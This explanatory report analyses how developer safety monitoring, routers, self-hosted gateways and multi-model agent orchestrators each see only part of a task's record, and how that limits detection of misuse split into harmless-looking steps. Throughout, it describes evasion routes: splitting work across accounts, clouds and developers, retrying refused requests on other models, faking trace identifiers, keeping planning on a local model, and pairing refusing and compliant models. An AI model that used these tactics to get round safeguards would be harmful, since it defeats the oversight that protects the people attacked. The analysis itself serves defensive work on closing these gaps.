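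The rules for flagged text are also unclear. Pogorelec reports that neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep copies once the data has reached the customer's storage. But Anthropic's two-year exception for flagged conversations, which covers even ZDR customers, may still apply. The terms of that exception do not mention EFS, though Anthropic elsewhere calls EFS a form of ZDR. If the exception applies, Anthropic would have evidence against a dishonest customer, but the privacy promise would be weaker than it sounds.

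### An employee who misuses a company account

Both systems suit this case well because the company has an interest in stopping the employee and can investigate what happened. Its security team can check whether the scan was part of an approved test, whether the employee normally works on those servers, and what happened on the machines afterwards. A developer can't see any of this and would have to guess from the same prompts.

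The alert may not go to the employer. In the running example, OpenAI's or Anthropic's customer is the operator of the coding assistant, and the employee works for a small firm that uses the assistant. The operator must work out which of its users sent the requests and then contact the firm. Cognition, which sells autonomous coding agents, welcomed EFS partly because its customers' identities would stay with Cognition. Anthropic doesn't require operators to send safety identifiers, and without them it can't tell an operator's users apart.

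The same difficulty affects enforcement under PSP. If OpenAI sees a severe alert with no safety identifier on an operator's account, it may have to choose between waiting for the operator to respond and restricting everyone who uses the account. The operator has reason to respond quickly because OpenAI makes ZDR customers responsible for their users' compliance.

Neither system helps much if the employee belongs to the security team that receives the alerts. A large bank can have a second team check the first, but a small company may have nobody else to do it.

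### A stolen key

Thieves steal companies' keys to run attacks, and Anthropic cites this as one reason for EFS. The thief's requests go into the victim's own storage, alongside weeks or months of normal work, depending on how long the victim keeps its records. If a key has only been used to summarise insurance claims, sudden requests for exploit code look odd even if each one is worded innocently. Anthropic built EFS to look for such signs, and the victim can revoke the key as soon as it understands the alert.

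The delay matters because a thief may need only a few hours. Neither company's announcement gives the time between a suspicious request and its alert. A Safety Case that arrives on Saturday morning may wait until Monday at a company with no weekend security staff. OpenAI has an advantage then because it also learns of the alert and could act before the victim does.

An intruder who has only a key for calling the model normally can't get into the victim's storage. But one who has broken into the whole cloud account might be able to reach and delete the records, audit logs and Safety Cases. Keeping the monitoring data in a separate account with different administrators would reduce this risk. The customer would have to set that up properly, whereas under ordinary retention the developer or the cloud already holds a copy that the intruder can't reach.

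### A customer that is the attacker

EFS is weakest when the customer itself is malicious, since its own staff receive the Safety Case. They can ignore it or learn from it, for example by rewording their requests and seeing whether another alert follows. Anthropic could still block individual requests with its live classifiers, but its announcement describes no way for it to learn about a pattern that only EFS has found. On Bedrock, AWS runs the analysis and could in principle act on an alert under its general power to question and suspend customers, but neither AWS nor Anthropic has said whether an EFS alert would trigger this.

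PSP does better because OpenAI doesn't depend on the customer to report itself. But a category and a severity are weak evidence. "Cyber, high" could describe a criminal group or a security firm testing a client's servers with permission. OpenAI would need the text to tell them apart, but the customer decides which parts to share, and a dishonest customer would leave out the worst ones.

OpenAI could then impose Safety Retention and read what the customer sends next. But it has to give written notice first, so an attacker would know to stop or move to another supplier. Even if the attacker carries on, OpenAI may retain only requests that its classifiers flag, so it would miss the innocuous steps between them.

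Screening customers for eligibility probably does more to exclude hostile ones than either monitoring system. OpenAI approves ZDR customers individually, and Anthropic limits EFS to organisations it considers eligible. Anthropic consulted a quarter of the Fortune 100 and every US bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system, and companies like these have little reason to run a hacking campaign through their own accounts. The screening is less reassuring for operators with thousands of users, because approving Cognition, for example, doesn't screen the people who use its agents. A front company might also pass. Neither system covers consumer accounts, so ordinary subscribers remain under the developers' usual retention rules.

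### Linking activity across customers, clouds and developers

Anthropic argues that detection requires correlating data "across time and accounts", and OpenAI also wants to catch people who coordinate across accounts. Both systems can plausibly link accounts that belong to one customer and share its storage, but linking accounts at different customers is harder.

A thief with keys from three customers could send the scan through the first, the question through the second and the script through the third. Each customer would then store a single request that looks harmless, so none of them could find a pattern. The developer's software may be able to read all three stores, but it would need three separate permissions, and neither company describes comparing one customer's text with another's. Many customers would object to such comparisons, since a bank, for example, may not want its prompts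 analysed alongside a competitor's.

OpenAI could compare the alerts instead. If 20 customers triggered alerts in the same severe category within an hour, that would suggest a common cause, such as a leaked batch of keys. OpenAI also collects account information and usage statistics that contain no customer text, which might help it connect the cases. But this works only if each customer's share of the activity is suspicious enough to trigger an alert, and the thief with three keys has triggered none.

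Correlating activity across clouds is even harder under EFS. AWS monitors Bedrock, Google monitors the Google-managed service, and Anthropic monitors its own routes. An attacker who works through three customers on three clouds also splits the record among three companies, each running its own copy of the safeguards.

An honest customer that uses both Claude and GPT is best placed to link activity across the two. It can hold the EFS and PSP records and send both companies' alerts to one security team. If the employee asks Claude for the scan and GPT for the script, that team could connect the two requests, which neither developer could do. The team would still need its own way of recognising the pattern, because each developer's software checks only that developer's traffic, and if each request looks harmless on its own, the team will receive no alert that prompts it to search the records.

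### How well the systems have been tested

The two announcements contain no detection rates, false-alarm rates or results from an outside audit. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* noted in August that OpenAI had not yet published the technical detail. OpenAI's documentation now refers customers to a whitepaper. Most of the public support for EFS comes from companies that helped design it. They can judge whether the storage and keys meet their legal duties, but they are less able to judge how many attacks the software would miss, because customers usually don't know about undetected attacks.

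A useful test would hide decomposed attacks in ordinary traffic and measure how many the monitor finds, how quickly it finds them, and how often it flags legitimate work. False alarms matter more than usual because each customer's staff have to deal with them. Suppose a bank has 50,000 employees who use Claude, and the monitor assesses each person's activity over a whole week. If it wrongly flagged one employee in a thousand, it would create 50 false Safety Cases a week. The bank's analysts would have to distinguish a real attack from these using cases that contain no prompts or answers.

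Customers also have to take the privacy protections partly on trust. Gogia told CBINEWS that the architecture was entirely feasible and that the hard part was verifying it. Sai Deep Tetali, who leads OpenAI's Private Stack team, discusses one possible method, confidential computing, in *Improving Safety with Privacy*. A processor runs a program in protected memory that even the machine's owner can't read. With remote attestation, the hardware also signs a fingerprint of the program. A customer could compare this with the fingerprint of a monitor that independent experts had examined, and release its key only if the two matched.

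This would give customers evidence that the monitor sends out only a category and a severity. But any change to the program changes its fingerprint, which makes updates a practical problem. Tetali lists software updates, appeals and incidents among the open challenges. A developer that learns of a new attack will want to update its monitor the same day, while a bank may need weeks to approve new software that can read its files.

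## What a router sees, keeps and passes on

Private Safety Processing covers only OpenAI's models, and Enterprise Frontier Safeguards covers only Anthropic's, but a router can handle requests to both companies' models. In August 2026, OpenRouter (2026) reported handling more than 10 trillion tokens a day from over 10 million developers and companies. That was about three times the May rate of 100 trillion a month reported in *May Release Spotlight* (Livermore, 2026).

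### One request, step by step

Suppose the coding assistant's operator sends Monday's scan to a Claude model through OpenRouter. The request carries an OpenRouter key that identifies the operator's account. The operator can tie a key to certain internet addresses, and since May OpenRouter has blocked requests from anywhere else. A thief who copies such a key therefore can't use it from another network.

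OpenRouter then applies the operator's guardrails, which are rules for how the operator's staff and programs may use the service. These rules can cap spending for each key, limit traffic to approved models, or require zero data retention (ZDR).

The operator has asked for Claude by name, so OpenRouter only has to choose a host, the company whose machines will run the model. If several hosts offer the model, OpenRouter picks one at random, giving most of the traffic to those that perform close to the best. If the request fails, it picks again from the remaining hosts.

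Random selection can scatter one person's requests across hosts. Suppose three hosts receive 60%, 30% and 10% of the traffic, and OpenRouter chooses independently for each request. The chance that Monday's scan, Wednesday's question and Friday's script all reach the same host is 0.6³ + 0.3³ + 0.1³, or about 24%, which leaves about a 76% chance that no host receives all three.

Two features help send related requests to the same host. Follow-up requests stay with one host while it still holds the earlier part of the conversation in its cache, a temporary store that saves it from processing the same text twice. An operator can also attach a session ID, and Livermore reports that requests with the same ID go to the same host and model. OpenRouter added this to improve caching, but it also gives one host a more complete record.

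OpenRouter forwards the text with a credential that the host will accept, returns the answer, charges for the tokens and logs the request.

### Whose account the developer sees

Most of what the developer learns about the customer depends on that credential. If an operator buys OpenRouter credits, OpenRouter sends the request to the host under its own account. When the host is Anthropic, its billing records show OpenRouter as the paying customer and don't include the operator.

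The developer may also keep fewer records of a request sent through a router than of the same request sent directly. OpenAI's *Your data* says that the company's abuse monitoring logs may contain prompts and responses, but OpenRouter sometimes negotiates stricter privacy terms than a host's usual ones.

With "bring your own key" (BYOK), the operator instead opens an account with a developer such as Anthropic or OpenAI and gives its API key to OpenRouter. OpenRouter encrypts the key and uses it for requests to that developer, according to OpenRouter's *BYOK*. The developer bills the operator, knows its history and can suspend its account, much as if the requests had come directly.

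A single customer can use both arrangements. If a request fails on the operator's key, OpenRouter can resend it through its shared account unless the operator has turned this off. The finance company Ramp's router also has this fallback on by default, according to its *Bring your own key*. If the operator's key reached its rate limit on Friday, OpenAI might receive the first two requests under the operator's account and the script under the router's. OpenAI would then have all the text but no common account linking the script to the earlier requests.

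### OpenAI's safety identifier

A safety identifier can distinguish the people who share an account. The operator attaches it to each request in a field called "safety_identifier". OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends using a hash of the person's username or email address. A hash is a string computed from the original text, and the same text always produces the same hash, so a returning user keeps the same identifier.

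The safety identifier replaces an older field called "user", according to OpenAI's *How to Incorporate a Safety Identifier*. OpenAI recommends the identifier for products that people use directly, but doesn't require it.

OpenAI's classifiers sort requests by risk. If a user may be breaking the rules, OpenAI can delay the answer while it runs more checks, and send nothing if the checks fail. When OpenAI is highly confident of a violation, it blocks the identifier attached to the request. Every later request with that identifier gets an error, and OpenAI currently has no way to unblock it.

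OpenAI wrote these rules for GPT-5 and gives risky or suspicious biological and chemical activity as examples of grounds for blocking an identifier. The employee's attempted break-in may therefore not lead to this kind of block, although OpenAI says its criteria can change.

The operator can lose access too. If its requests repeatedly reach a high risk level, OpenAI returns an error and emails a warning. If they continue past a deadline, usually seven days, OpenAI cuts off the whole organisation. If the operator sends user identifiers, OpenAI can cut off one person instead, and the operator can have OpenAI's notices about that person sent to its own investigators.

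Suppose the assistant has 5,000 users who each send ten requests a week. Without identifiers, the employee's three requests are among 50,000 from one account. Identifiers let OpenAI examine all ten of the employee's requests together.

That advantage disappears if one person has several identifiers. For visitors who haven't signed in, OpenAI suggests sending a session ID, which can change between visits. The three requests could then appear to come from three people, and a block after Friday's would not affect the next visit. A blocked user can get a new identifier by opening another account with the operator, so OpenAI asks operators to prevent this. Operators must also send the same value through each of OpenAI's interfaces, because a value sent with text requests doesn't carry over to images or voice.

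Giving everyone the same identifier causes the opposite problem. One person's misuse could then get all 5,000 users blocked, and OpenAI couldn't undo it.

All of this relies on an honest operator. OpenAI can't check that a hash represents one real person, so an operator running its own attack could invent a new identifier for every request.

### What happens to the identifier at a router

According to OpenRouter's *User Tracking*, the operator can label each end user, and OpenRouter mixes that label into its own hash. OpenRouter sends the hash to hosts that require a user identity, but never forwards the original label. If the operator supplies no label, all its users share one hash that represents its OpenRouter account.

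For hosts that require an identity, the possibilities are:

| How the request travels | Account the developer sees | What the hash represents |
|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter's shared account, no user label | OpenRouter's | The operator's whole OpenRouter account |
| OpenRouter's shared account, with a user label | OpenRouter's | One end user |
| The operator's own key, no user label | The operator's | The operator's whole OpenRouter account |
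| The operator's own key, with a user label | The operator's | One end user |

Even in the first case, the developer can block one of OpenRouter's customers without blocking the rest. But if that customer is the coding assistant, all its users lose access because of one employee.

Because OpenRouter changes the label, the same developer can also receive two labels for one person. If the operator sends some of the employee's requests directly to OpenAI and others through OpenRouter, OpenAI receives a different label on each route. Blocking the label used on the direct route wouldn't block the employee's requests through OpenRouter.

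Vercel, a web hosting company that also runs a router, instead forwards the operator's own value to OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta, according to its *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers*. The value stays the same when a request falls back to another model or host. If the operator used the same value for direct requests and those sent through Vercel, the employee would have one label at OpenAI. Vercel also sends the label with requests for Claude on Bedrock, but there it reaches AWS rather than Anthropic.

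Operators can register their end users with OpenRouter, but deactivating a user's registration doesn't stop that user's requests. The operator has to block the user in its own application.

### What OpenRouter keeps

By default, OpenRouter stores information about each request, such as the number of tokens and the response time, but not the prompt or the answer. On Saturday it could still tell that the operator's account had sent the three requests and which models had answered, but not what the requests were about. OpenRouter doesn't offer to delete these activity logs.

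Such records help detect stolen keys. If a key is normally used to send short requests to one model during office hours, long requests to five models overnight look suspicious. The records are much less useful for detecting the employee, whose three requests may not differ in size or timing from ordinary work.

Customers can choose to store the text. In June, OpenRouter promised in *Input & Output Logging* to hold it for at least three months, in a separate storage area that OpenRouter wouldn't use. This could preserve the employee's requests to Claude and GPT together for longer than the 30 days that AWS and Google allow for Fable, but the record is for the customer to review. A separate setting lets OpenRouter use a customer's text to improve its product in return for a 1% discount.

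OpenRouter also takes a small sample of prompts and has a model sort them by subject. Unless the customer has accepted the discount, OpenRouter stores the result without any link to the account. It could then tell that more people were asking about software vulnerabilities, but not which customers were asking.

OpenRouter's no-storage rule has one broader exception, for models that some hosts offer only under "Safety Retention", which permits storage to prevent abuse but not for training. OpenRouter writes that "OpenRouter or the provider" may keep prompts and answers from any request to these models, even if no classifier has flagged it. OpenRouter may therefore hold some text that would help an investigation, but it doesn't say how much.

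### Retention settings and content filters

OpenRouter sorts its hosts' data policies into zero data retention (ZDR), Safety Retention, and everything else. A customer can require ZDR for all its traffic, for one group of models, or for a single request. If OpenRouter can't determine a host's policy, it assumes the host keeps the text and trains on it.

Since October 18, Google has required Safety Retention for its own models on Vertex. For these models, it keeps only the prompts that its classifiers flag. When a customer turns on ZDR, OpenRouter still allows Safety Retention by default for ordinary accounts, but not for enterprise accounts. This difference makes some sense for detecting misuse, because anyone can open an ordinary account, but the enterprise default leaves little to investigate when someone steals an enterprise customer's key.

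The strictest setting also makes some models unavailable. A customer that accepts only ZDR should not be able to reach Fable on its ordinary terms, because of Anthropic's 30-day rule.

Even a strict setting doesn't cover the whole trace. The router's ZDR rules apply to the companies that run models, but an agent may also use a web search service with its own retention policy. If the employee's agent looks up the old login program, the search company may keep the query after the model's host has discarded the prompt.

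OpenRouter's content filters mainly protect the customer. Livermore describes one that compares requests with more than 30 patterns typical of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text an AI model will read. Another removes personal information before the request leaves for the host. Neither checks for customers who openly ask for help with a break-in. The customer decides whether to turn the filters on.

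OpenRouter treats child sexual abuse material differently and decided to screen every request for it, including those under ZDR. It planned to start on October 27, but in December its privacy page still described the screening in the future tense. It intends to check requests as they pass through and store only suspected material. During this check, OpenRouter could also run classifiers for cyberattacks or weapons, and keep a risk score for each account without keeping the text.

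### Could the router do the monitoring?

A router can see the same customer using competing models, which no single developer can. If the employee sends the scan to Claude and the script to GPT, OpenRouter handles both under one account.

A router can also see when someone takes a refused request to other models. Suppose Claude refuses to write Friday's script, and the employee sends the same request to GPT, then to Gemini, until one writes it. Each developer receives one request, and the last doesn't know that two other models have refused it. The router handles every attempt and every answer, so it could treat repeated refusals as a warning. OpenRouter's May advertisement for a trust and safety lead, JobGrid's *Trust and Safety Lead* (2026), listed "preventing users from routing around restrictions" among the job's challenges, along with detecting coordinated abuse across accounts, usage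 and payments.

Stripe, OpenRouter's new owner, could help with the payments. It announced on November 10 that it had completed the purchase (FinWave Japan, *Stripe、AIモデル選択基盤「OpenRouter」の買収を完了、収益とコスト最適化を支援*, 2026). OpenRouter praised Stripe's skill at managing fraud and abuse, and expected both to become harder for AI companies to deal with. If several seemingly unrelated accounts pay with the same card, Stripe's fraud tools might connect them even if their prompts have nothing in common. But in its announcement, Stripe mostly discussed helping businesses manage their costs and revenue, so it is too early to count this as a safeguard.

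OpenRouter may not be able to make use of its position, because by default it keeps almost nothing that would help it connect three related requests over a week. A running score could catch repeated refusals or a series of openly suspicious prompts, but it would do little against decomposed misuse, in which each request looks harmless.

OpenRouter also sees only what customers send through it. The employee could request the scan through the coding assistant and the script through a personal ChatGPT account. Anyone who learns that a router monitors closely can open accounts directly with two developers or choose another router.

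OpenRouter described itself in August as a 90-person company, which is one employee for more than 110,000 developers and companies. It was advertising for one person to build its trust and safety function from scratch, write the policies, investigate cases and hear appeals. That person would also handle sanctions and payment abuse, and combine many model developers' different rules into one enforcement system. Software can sort most cases, but a person still has to decide the difficult ones.

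### What the router can't verify

A router can tell its customers what a host has promised to do with their text, but it can't easily check whether the host keeps that promise. HD Moore's team at the security company Dragos tested this with two million prompts containing canary tokens, pieces of fake data that reveal when someone uses them (Moore, 2026, *Three breaches, endless leaks*). Each prompt contained a unique web address and fake AWS keys for an empty account (*Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter*, 2026). Anyone who tried a key must have got it from a prompt, and the researchers could tell from the key which prompt it was.

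The team ran the test from July to November 2026 and found that attackers had broken into at least three hosts. Cornelißen (2026), in *Dragos*, reports that the earliest break-in dated from mid-July and that none of the three knew until Dragos told them. Intermediaries had also read prompts and passed them to companies that should not have received them, even when the request was marked for zero data retention (ZDR). These findings are a minimum, because the test would have missed a thief who read the prompts but never tried the keys.

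On November 22, OpenRouter announced in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it had removed three hosts and withdrawn zero-data-retention (ZDR) status from 125 endpoints, some as a precaution. An endpoint is OpenRouter's term for a particular model at a particular host. The company found no breach of its own systems. By then, Novita, Phala and Together had published notices. None of the three is a large frontier developer or cloud, but some affected hosts had published nothing.

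OpenRouter plans to run similar tests regularly and is examining network paths to find hosts that forward requests to third parties. Secret forwarding affects misuse detection as well as privacy. If a host passes the employee's script request to another company, OpenRouter's log lists the wrong recipient, and an investigator would ask the wrong company for the text.

### Gateways that customers run themselves

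Some operators use LiteLLM, the self-hosted gateway, instead of an outside router. LiteLLM translates requests into the format each developer expects. Its *Router Architecture (Fallbacks / Retries)* describes a retry layer nested inside a fallback layer. Marks lists Netflix, Adobe, SAP and Stripe among LiteLLM's users. Stripe was using it in April, a few months before agreeing to buy OpenRouter.

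The operator supplies its own keys, so each developer sees a single key for the operator's account. Developers receive the employee's identity only if the operator sets the gateway to forward it. The gateway can hold the logs for every model in one place. An honest operator that keeps these logs could find the employee's scan in the Claude logs and script in the GPT logs, both tied to the employee's company login.

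With LiteLLM, however, no outside company sees the combined traffic, because only the customer holds all the requests. A customer who uses OpenRouter for an attack has to send the requests through a company that could stop it.

A company that runs its own gateway also has to trust the people who supply the code. In March 2026, LiteLLM suffered a supply-chain compromise, in which an attacker tampers with software before users install it. Such an attack can expose a company even if it keeps every prompt inside its own network, because the company installs the altered program there.

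A gateway is an especially valuable target because it holds working keys for every developer the operator uses, and all the prompts pass through it in plain text. Malicious code there could copy both. A thief could then use the keys to send requests to several developers, and each would attribute them to the operator. These requests wouldn't pass through the operator's gateway, so they wouldn't appear in its logs. To find them, the operator would have to compare those logs with the usage each developer had billed.

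## How an agent that uses several developers' models divides one task's record

A router forwards a request largely as the operator wrote it, but an orchestrator writes new requests. A company that runs one of the models can therefore receive its whole part of a task without learning what the task is for.

### How one request becomes many

To handle the employee's larger request, a security review of all the company's servers, the orchestrator's model makes a plan and, for each part, calls a tool that starts a subagent with a written prompt. According to *Subagents*, Cursor's documentation for its coding agent, a subagent starts with a "clean context" and can't see the earlier conversation, so the parent agent has to put all the relevant information in the prompt. Each subagent does its part and returns a final message. The orchestrator merges these messages into an answer or uses them to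 write the next prompts.

The prompt for the scan might be "Check the machines on this list and report which ones run an outdated login program." The subagent can do the work with only that prompt, so the orchestrator doesn't need to mention the security review.

Anthropic describes a similar division for agents built with its own software. The parent agent passes only a prompt to an ordinary subagent and gets back only the subagent's final message. Subagents can start their own subagents, and Cursor allows two levels of them below the main agent. Each new prompt may omit the original purpose.

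Some subagents do receive the task's purpose. Claude can start a "fork", a subagent that copies the whole conversation so far. The software company LangChain says the built-in general-purpose subagent in its coding agent, Deep Agents Code, inherits the parent's conversation and instructions by default. Whoever runs the model for such a subagent can read the user's original request. An orchestrator can also mention the goal in an ordinary prompt to a subagent. It is reasonable to expect that many prompts omit the goal, but nobody, including Cursor and Anthropic, has published a figure.

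### Where the tool results go

The orchestrator's model and the model that does the work may come from different developers. A subagent in Cursor uses its parent's model by default, but a programmer can assign it another, and the parent agent can specify a model when it starts the subagent. Cursor's built-in search subagent defaults to a faster model.

Suppose Claude plans the security review and gives the scan to a GPT subagent. GPT calls the scanning tool and receives the raw results for every server, but Claude receives only a sentence reporting that nine servers run the old program. If both developers serve their models directly, Anthropic has the reason for the scan and OpenAI has the raw results. Claude might then put the nine server names in a prompt for a Gemini subagent, and Google would receive the targets but neither the reason for the scan nor its raw results.

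Subagents can also exchange information through files. Cursor's subagents share one copy of the project by default, so one can save a list of servers that another opens later. If the two subagents use different developers' models, the second model's developer receives the list's contents but may have no way to know that another developer's model produced it.

The developer of the orchestrator's model is usually in the best position to detect misuse, because that model reads the user's request, writes the prompts and receives the reports. But the orchestrator can also be a script that runs outside the conversation, which Anthropic recommends for jobs with dozens or hundreds of agents. If a person writes the script, no model needs to see the whole plan. Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, built an experimental attack this way, using an expert's list of steps and a fresh agent for each step.

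### Products that mix developers' models

Perplexity, known for its AI search engine, launched an agent called Computer in February 2026. According to VentureBeat, a user gives it a broad objective and it divides the work among models. *After months of quiet, Perplexity's CEO steps into the OpenClaw moment* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Computer coordinated 19 models at launch. Claude Opus 4.6 handled orchestration and coding, Gemini did deep research, Grok took small jobs that needed a quick answer, and ChatGPT 5.2 searched widely and recalled details from long texts.

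Docker Agent, a framework from the software company Docker, lets people build something similar themselves. They write a short configuration file that lists the agents and assigns each one a model. In Docker's example, a Claude model coordinates, a GPT model writes code, and a Qwen model on the user's own machine helps with routine work. The same file can include models reached through Bedrock or OpenRouter, so it can set up every route covered so far.

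Mixing models can save money and time. Docker suggests using expensive models for complex reasoning and cheaper or local ones for routine tasks. Cursor's search subagent can run ten searches in the time the main agent would need for one. Mixing models doesn't always save money, though. Cursor warns that five subagents working in parallel use roughly five times as many tokens as a single agent.

Models also have different strengths. Aravind Srinivas, Perplexity's chief executive, told Goldman that Perplexity combines models for the same reason people build teams with varied skills. Using several developers' models makes the company less dependent on any one developer. He wasn't worried that a developer might limit access, because Perplexity could adapt.

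Operators can also have one model check another's work. GitHub's *Agents and Subagents* suggests using subagents to compare approaches across models. Cursor recommends using a separate subagent to verify finished work, because models sometimes report a task as done when it isn't. A model from another developer may be less likely to repeat the first model's mistake.

Mixing models is poor evidence of misuse. An attacker might do it to hide a plan, but these ordinary reasons for it are common. Srinivas said more than half of Perplexity's enterprise users already chose multiple models in a single workday.

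### A task with 40 calls

Suppose the coding assistant's operator runs the orchestrator, and the security review takes 40 model calls:

- 18 go to developer A's model through a cloud platform that runs the model itself, as AWS does with Claude on Bedrock.
- 12 go to developer B through a router, which uses its own shared account.
- 6 go directly to developer C.
- 4 go to an open-weight model on the operator's own machine.

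The companies can then read and link the following:

| Party | Calls it can read | Share of the task | What it can use to link them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | 40 | 100% | Its own trace and user accounts |
| Cloud platform | 18 | 45% | The operator's cloud account |
| Developer A | 0 | 0% | Nothing |
| Router | 12 | 30% | The operator's router account, and a session ID if the operator sends one |
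| Developer B | 12 | 30% | A user label, if the router forwards one |
| Developer C | 6 | 15% | The operator's account, and a safety identifier if the operator sends one |

No outside company can read more than 18 of the 40 calls (45%). The router and developer B read the same 12, so combining their records would not cover any more calls. Only the operator can hold all 40. The table shows what each company can read as a call passes through. How much a company still has a week later depends on its retention rules.

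The gap is larger when a company needs to compare calls with each other. Forty calls form 40 × 39 / 2 = 780 pairs. The cloud's 18 calls form 153 of them, so a company that can read 45% of the calls can compare only about 20% of the pairs. The router's calls form 66 pairs and developer C's form 15. If each outside company looks only at its own records, together they cover 234 pairs, or 30%. Only the operator can compare the other 70%, which include every pair that combines calls from different routes. In decomposed misuse, the harmful combination may be in one of those pairs.

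Counting calls is still a crude measure, because some reveal much more than others. A model doesn't normally retain earlier calls, so an agent sends the relevant conversation again each time. If the orchestrator uses developer A's model, its last planning call might contain the employee's request and every subagent's report. The cloud would then have the outline of all 40 calls after receiving 18 of them (45%). If the local model does the planning instead, the cloud might receive the same number of calls, but only as pieces of programming work with no explanation.

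The routes can also overlap. If the router sent its 12 calls to a copy of developer B's model on the same cloud platform, the cloud provider could read 30 of the 40 calls, or 75%. However, 18 would come from the operator's account and 12 from the router's, so the provider would have most of the text but no common account linking the calls to one task.

### How an operator puts the trace back together

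Large software systems had this problem before AI agents did. Loading a single web page may involve dozens of programs, and when one fails, engineers need to find out which. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets standards for recording what software does, provides the usual solution.

When the employee's request arrives, the operator's software gives the task a trace ID and gives its first step a span ID. A span is the record of one step, such as a model call or a tool call. When the orchestrator starts the scan subagent, the software passes it the trace ID and the span ID of the current step. The software gives the subagent's step a new span ID, keeps the same trace ID, and records the earlier step's span ID as the parent ID. After the task, the operator can collect every span with the same trace ID and use the parent IDs to rebuild the tree of steps.

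According to OpenTelemetry's *Context propagation*, programs usually send a 32-character trace ID and a 16-character parent ID in a line called "traceparent". The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools, documents a convention for carrying these IDs in tool requests. Anthropic's Claude Code can also connect subagents this way, placing each subagent's model and tool calls under the parent's tool call so that the whole chain of delegation appears as one trace.

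The operator's own software can record a span for each call it sends, without the outside developers' help. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines what each span should contain. In the April 2026 version, which OpenTelemetry still marked as in development, the fields included the provider, the model requested, the model that answered, the number of tokens and an identifier for the conversation.

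The provider field can be wrong. Many services accept requests in OpenAI's format, so software may record OpenAI as the provider even if the request went to a router and a Claude model answered. OpenTelemetry suggests using the model name and server address to identify which system the operator used.

A trace in OpenTelemetry's sense may also contain no text. Under OpenTelemetry's conventions, software should not record prompts and answers by default, because they can be very large and may contain private information. Docker follows this rule, and Docker Agent users must also turn on tracing and supply an address for the records. The self-hosted agent OpenClaw leaves out text by default as well. Even if its user turns on text capture, it omits system prompts and the model's private reasoning, according to OpenClaw's *Privacy and trace context*.

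By default, the operator in the example may have 40 linked spans and no prompts. It could tell that a subagent called developer C's model six times and ran a tool between calls, but not what the subagent asked. To keep the text as well, an operator can store it separately under tighter access rules and put a reference to it in each span. OpenTelemetry recommends this where privacy or the volume of data is a concern.

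A trace ID usually covers one request and the work that follows from it. The employee's scan on Monday, question on Wednesday and script on Friday would normally produce three traces. Claude Code adds a session ID that can link queries within one session. To link the week's sessions, the operator also needs the employee's login or another lasting identifier.

Traces can break within a single company too. If a program sends OpenClaw a request with a missing or badly formatted trace ID, OpenClaw starts a new trace without reporting an error. The operator might then mistake part of a task's record for the whole record.

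### Why trace identifiers usually stop at the company boundary

An operator could send its trace ID to every developer, but OpenTelemetry advises caution about sending identifiers to services the operator doesn't own or trust. The identifiers might reveal how the operator's internal systems fit together or how its business works. The risk is greater with "baggage", extra information that can travel alongside the identifiers. OpenTelemetry says that if a programmer puts a user ID in baggage, automatic tools may add it to most outgoing requests, including those to other companies' services.

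The recipient also has reason to be cautious, because anyone can invent a trace ID. OpenTelemetry therefore suggests that services ignore or clean up identifiers from untrusted sources. An attacker could attach a new ID to every call to make one task look like 40. An attacker who learned another customer's trace ID could copy it to make the attack look like part of that customer's work.

These are configuration choices, and some software does send identifiers outside. When tracing is on, OpenClaw may include a traceparent line in its requests to models. It removes any such line added by a plugin, so that plugins can't fake a connection to another task. If the cloud, the router and developer C all received the same trace ID, they could use it to match their parts of the record, but they would have to log it and agree to compare it with one another. OpenClaw is open source, so a user could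 change the code to avoid this.

### When a software company runs the orchestrator

Perplexity runs Computer on its own cloud systems. As the operator in the 40-call example, it would receive the customer's request and handle every prompt and result, including those for the four calls to the local model, which would run on a machine Perplexity controlled. It could compare the task with the customer's earlier work and close the account if it found misuse.

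Perplexity states in Slack's app directory that it stores data indefinitely, though it can also delete the data. If that data includes the prompts its orchestrator writes, Perplexity could also review a whole task weeks later.

The outside developers depend on Perplexity to look at the whole task and to send the safety identifiers they need to tell its customers apart. Perplexity can't use linear probes on their models, so a thorough check would combine its view of the whole task with what each developer can see inside its own model.

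A company that sells an orchestrator may not keep a full record of each task. Cursor charges for each request according to the model that ran, and its usage dashboard lists that model. Cursor can tell that an account used both Claude and GPT on Friday, but these billing records wouldn't show what either model did. Cursor also lets customers run some of its agents on their own machines, so part of a task may run on a computer Cursor doesn't control.

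### When the user runs the orchestrator

The operator of Docker Agent or OpenClaw may be the person who wants the task done. An honest company that runs Docker Agent on its own server can still monitor its employees if it turns on full tracing and keeps them from changing the settings or deleting the records. This is much like what it can do with a self-hosted gateway.

If an attacker runs OpenClaw on a home computer, the only complete record belongs to the attacker, who can leave tracing off or delete the files afterwards. The attacker also decides which company receives which part of the task, and can keep the planning on a local model so that no company sees the goal.

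The other companies can still act on what they receive. If the cloud platform detects misuse in its 18 calls, it can block them and close the account. But the attacker could then edit the configuration file to assign that part of the task to another model. No outside company can block the four calls to the local model, because they never leave the attacker's computer.

Srinivas, who was promoting his own product, argued to Goldman that running an agent in Perplexity's cloud is safer than running OpenClaw locally. He meant safer for users, whose files and passwords a local agent can reach. For misuse detection, the advantage of a hosted agent is that someone other than the user holds the record.

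A self-run agent may still leave evidence on the computer that runs it. According to Anthropic, Claude Code saves each subagent's transcript in a separate file, which remains until a scheduled cleanup, independently of the main conversation. An investigator who seized the computer might recover the details of a scan that the main conversation had reduced to one sentence. By then the attack would probably be over, and the attacker could have deleted the transcripts.

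## What a partial view does to misuse detection

A developer that tests only its own model for misuse can miss harm that requires combining it with another model. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, paired capable frontier models that refused harmful requests with weaker open-weight models that were more willing to comply. The frontier model did the difficult but harmless part of a task, and the weaker model did the easier, harmful part.

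In one experiment, researchers tried to get models to write programs with a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus never succeeded alone, because it nearly always refused. Llama 2 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, succeeded alone about 3% of the time at best. Together they succeeded in 43% of 300 cases. Both models are long outdated, but success generally rose when the researchers replaced either one with a stronger model.

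GPT-4 graded the programs, so the 43% may be off, though grading errors are unlikely to explain such a large jump. Jones and colleagues also didn't try every known jailbreak on Claude, so an attacker might have done as well with Claude alone.

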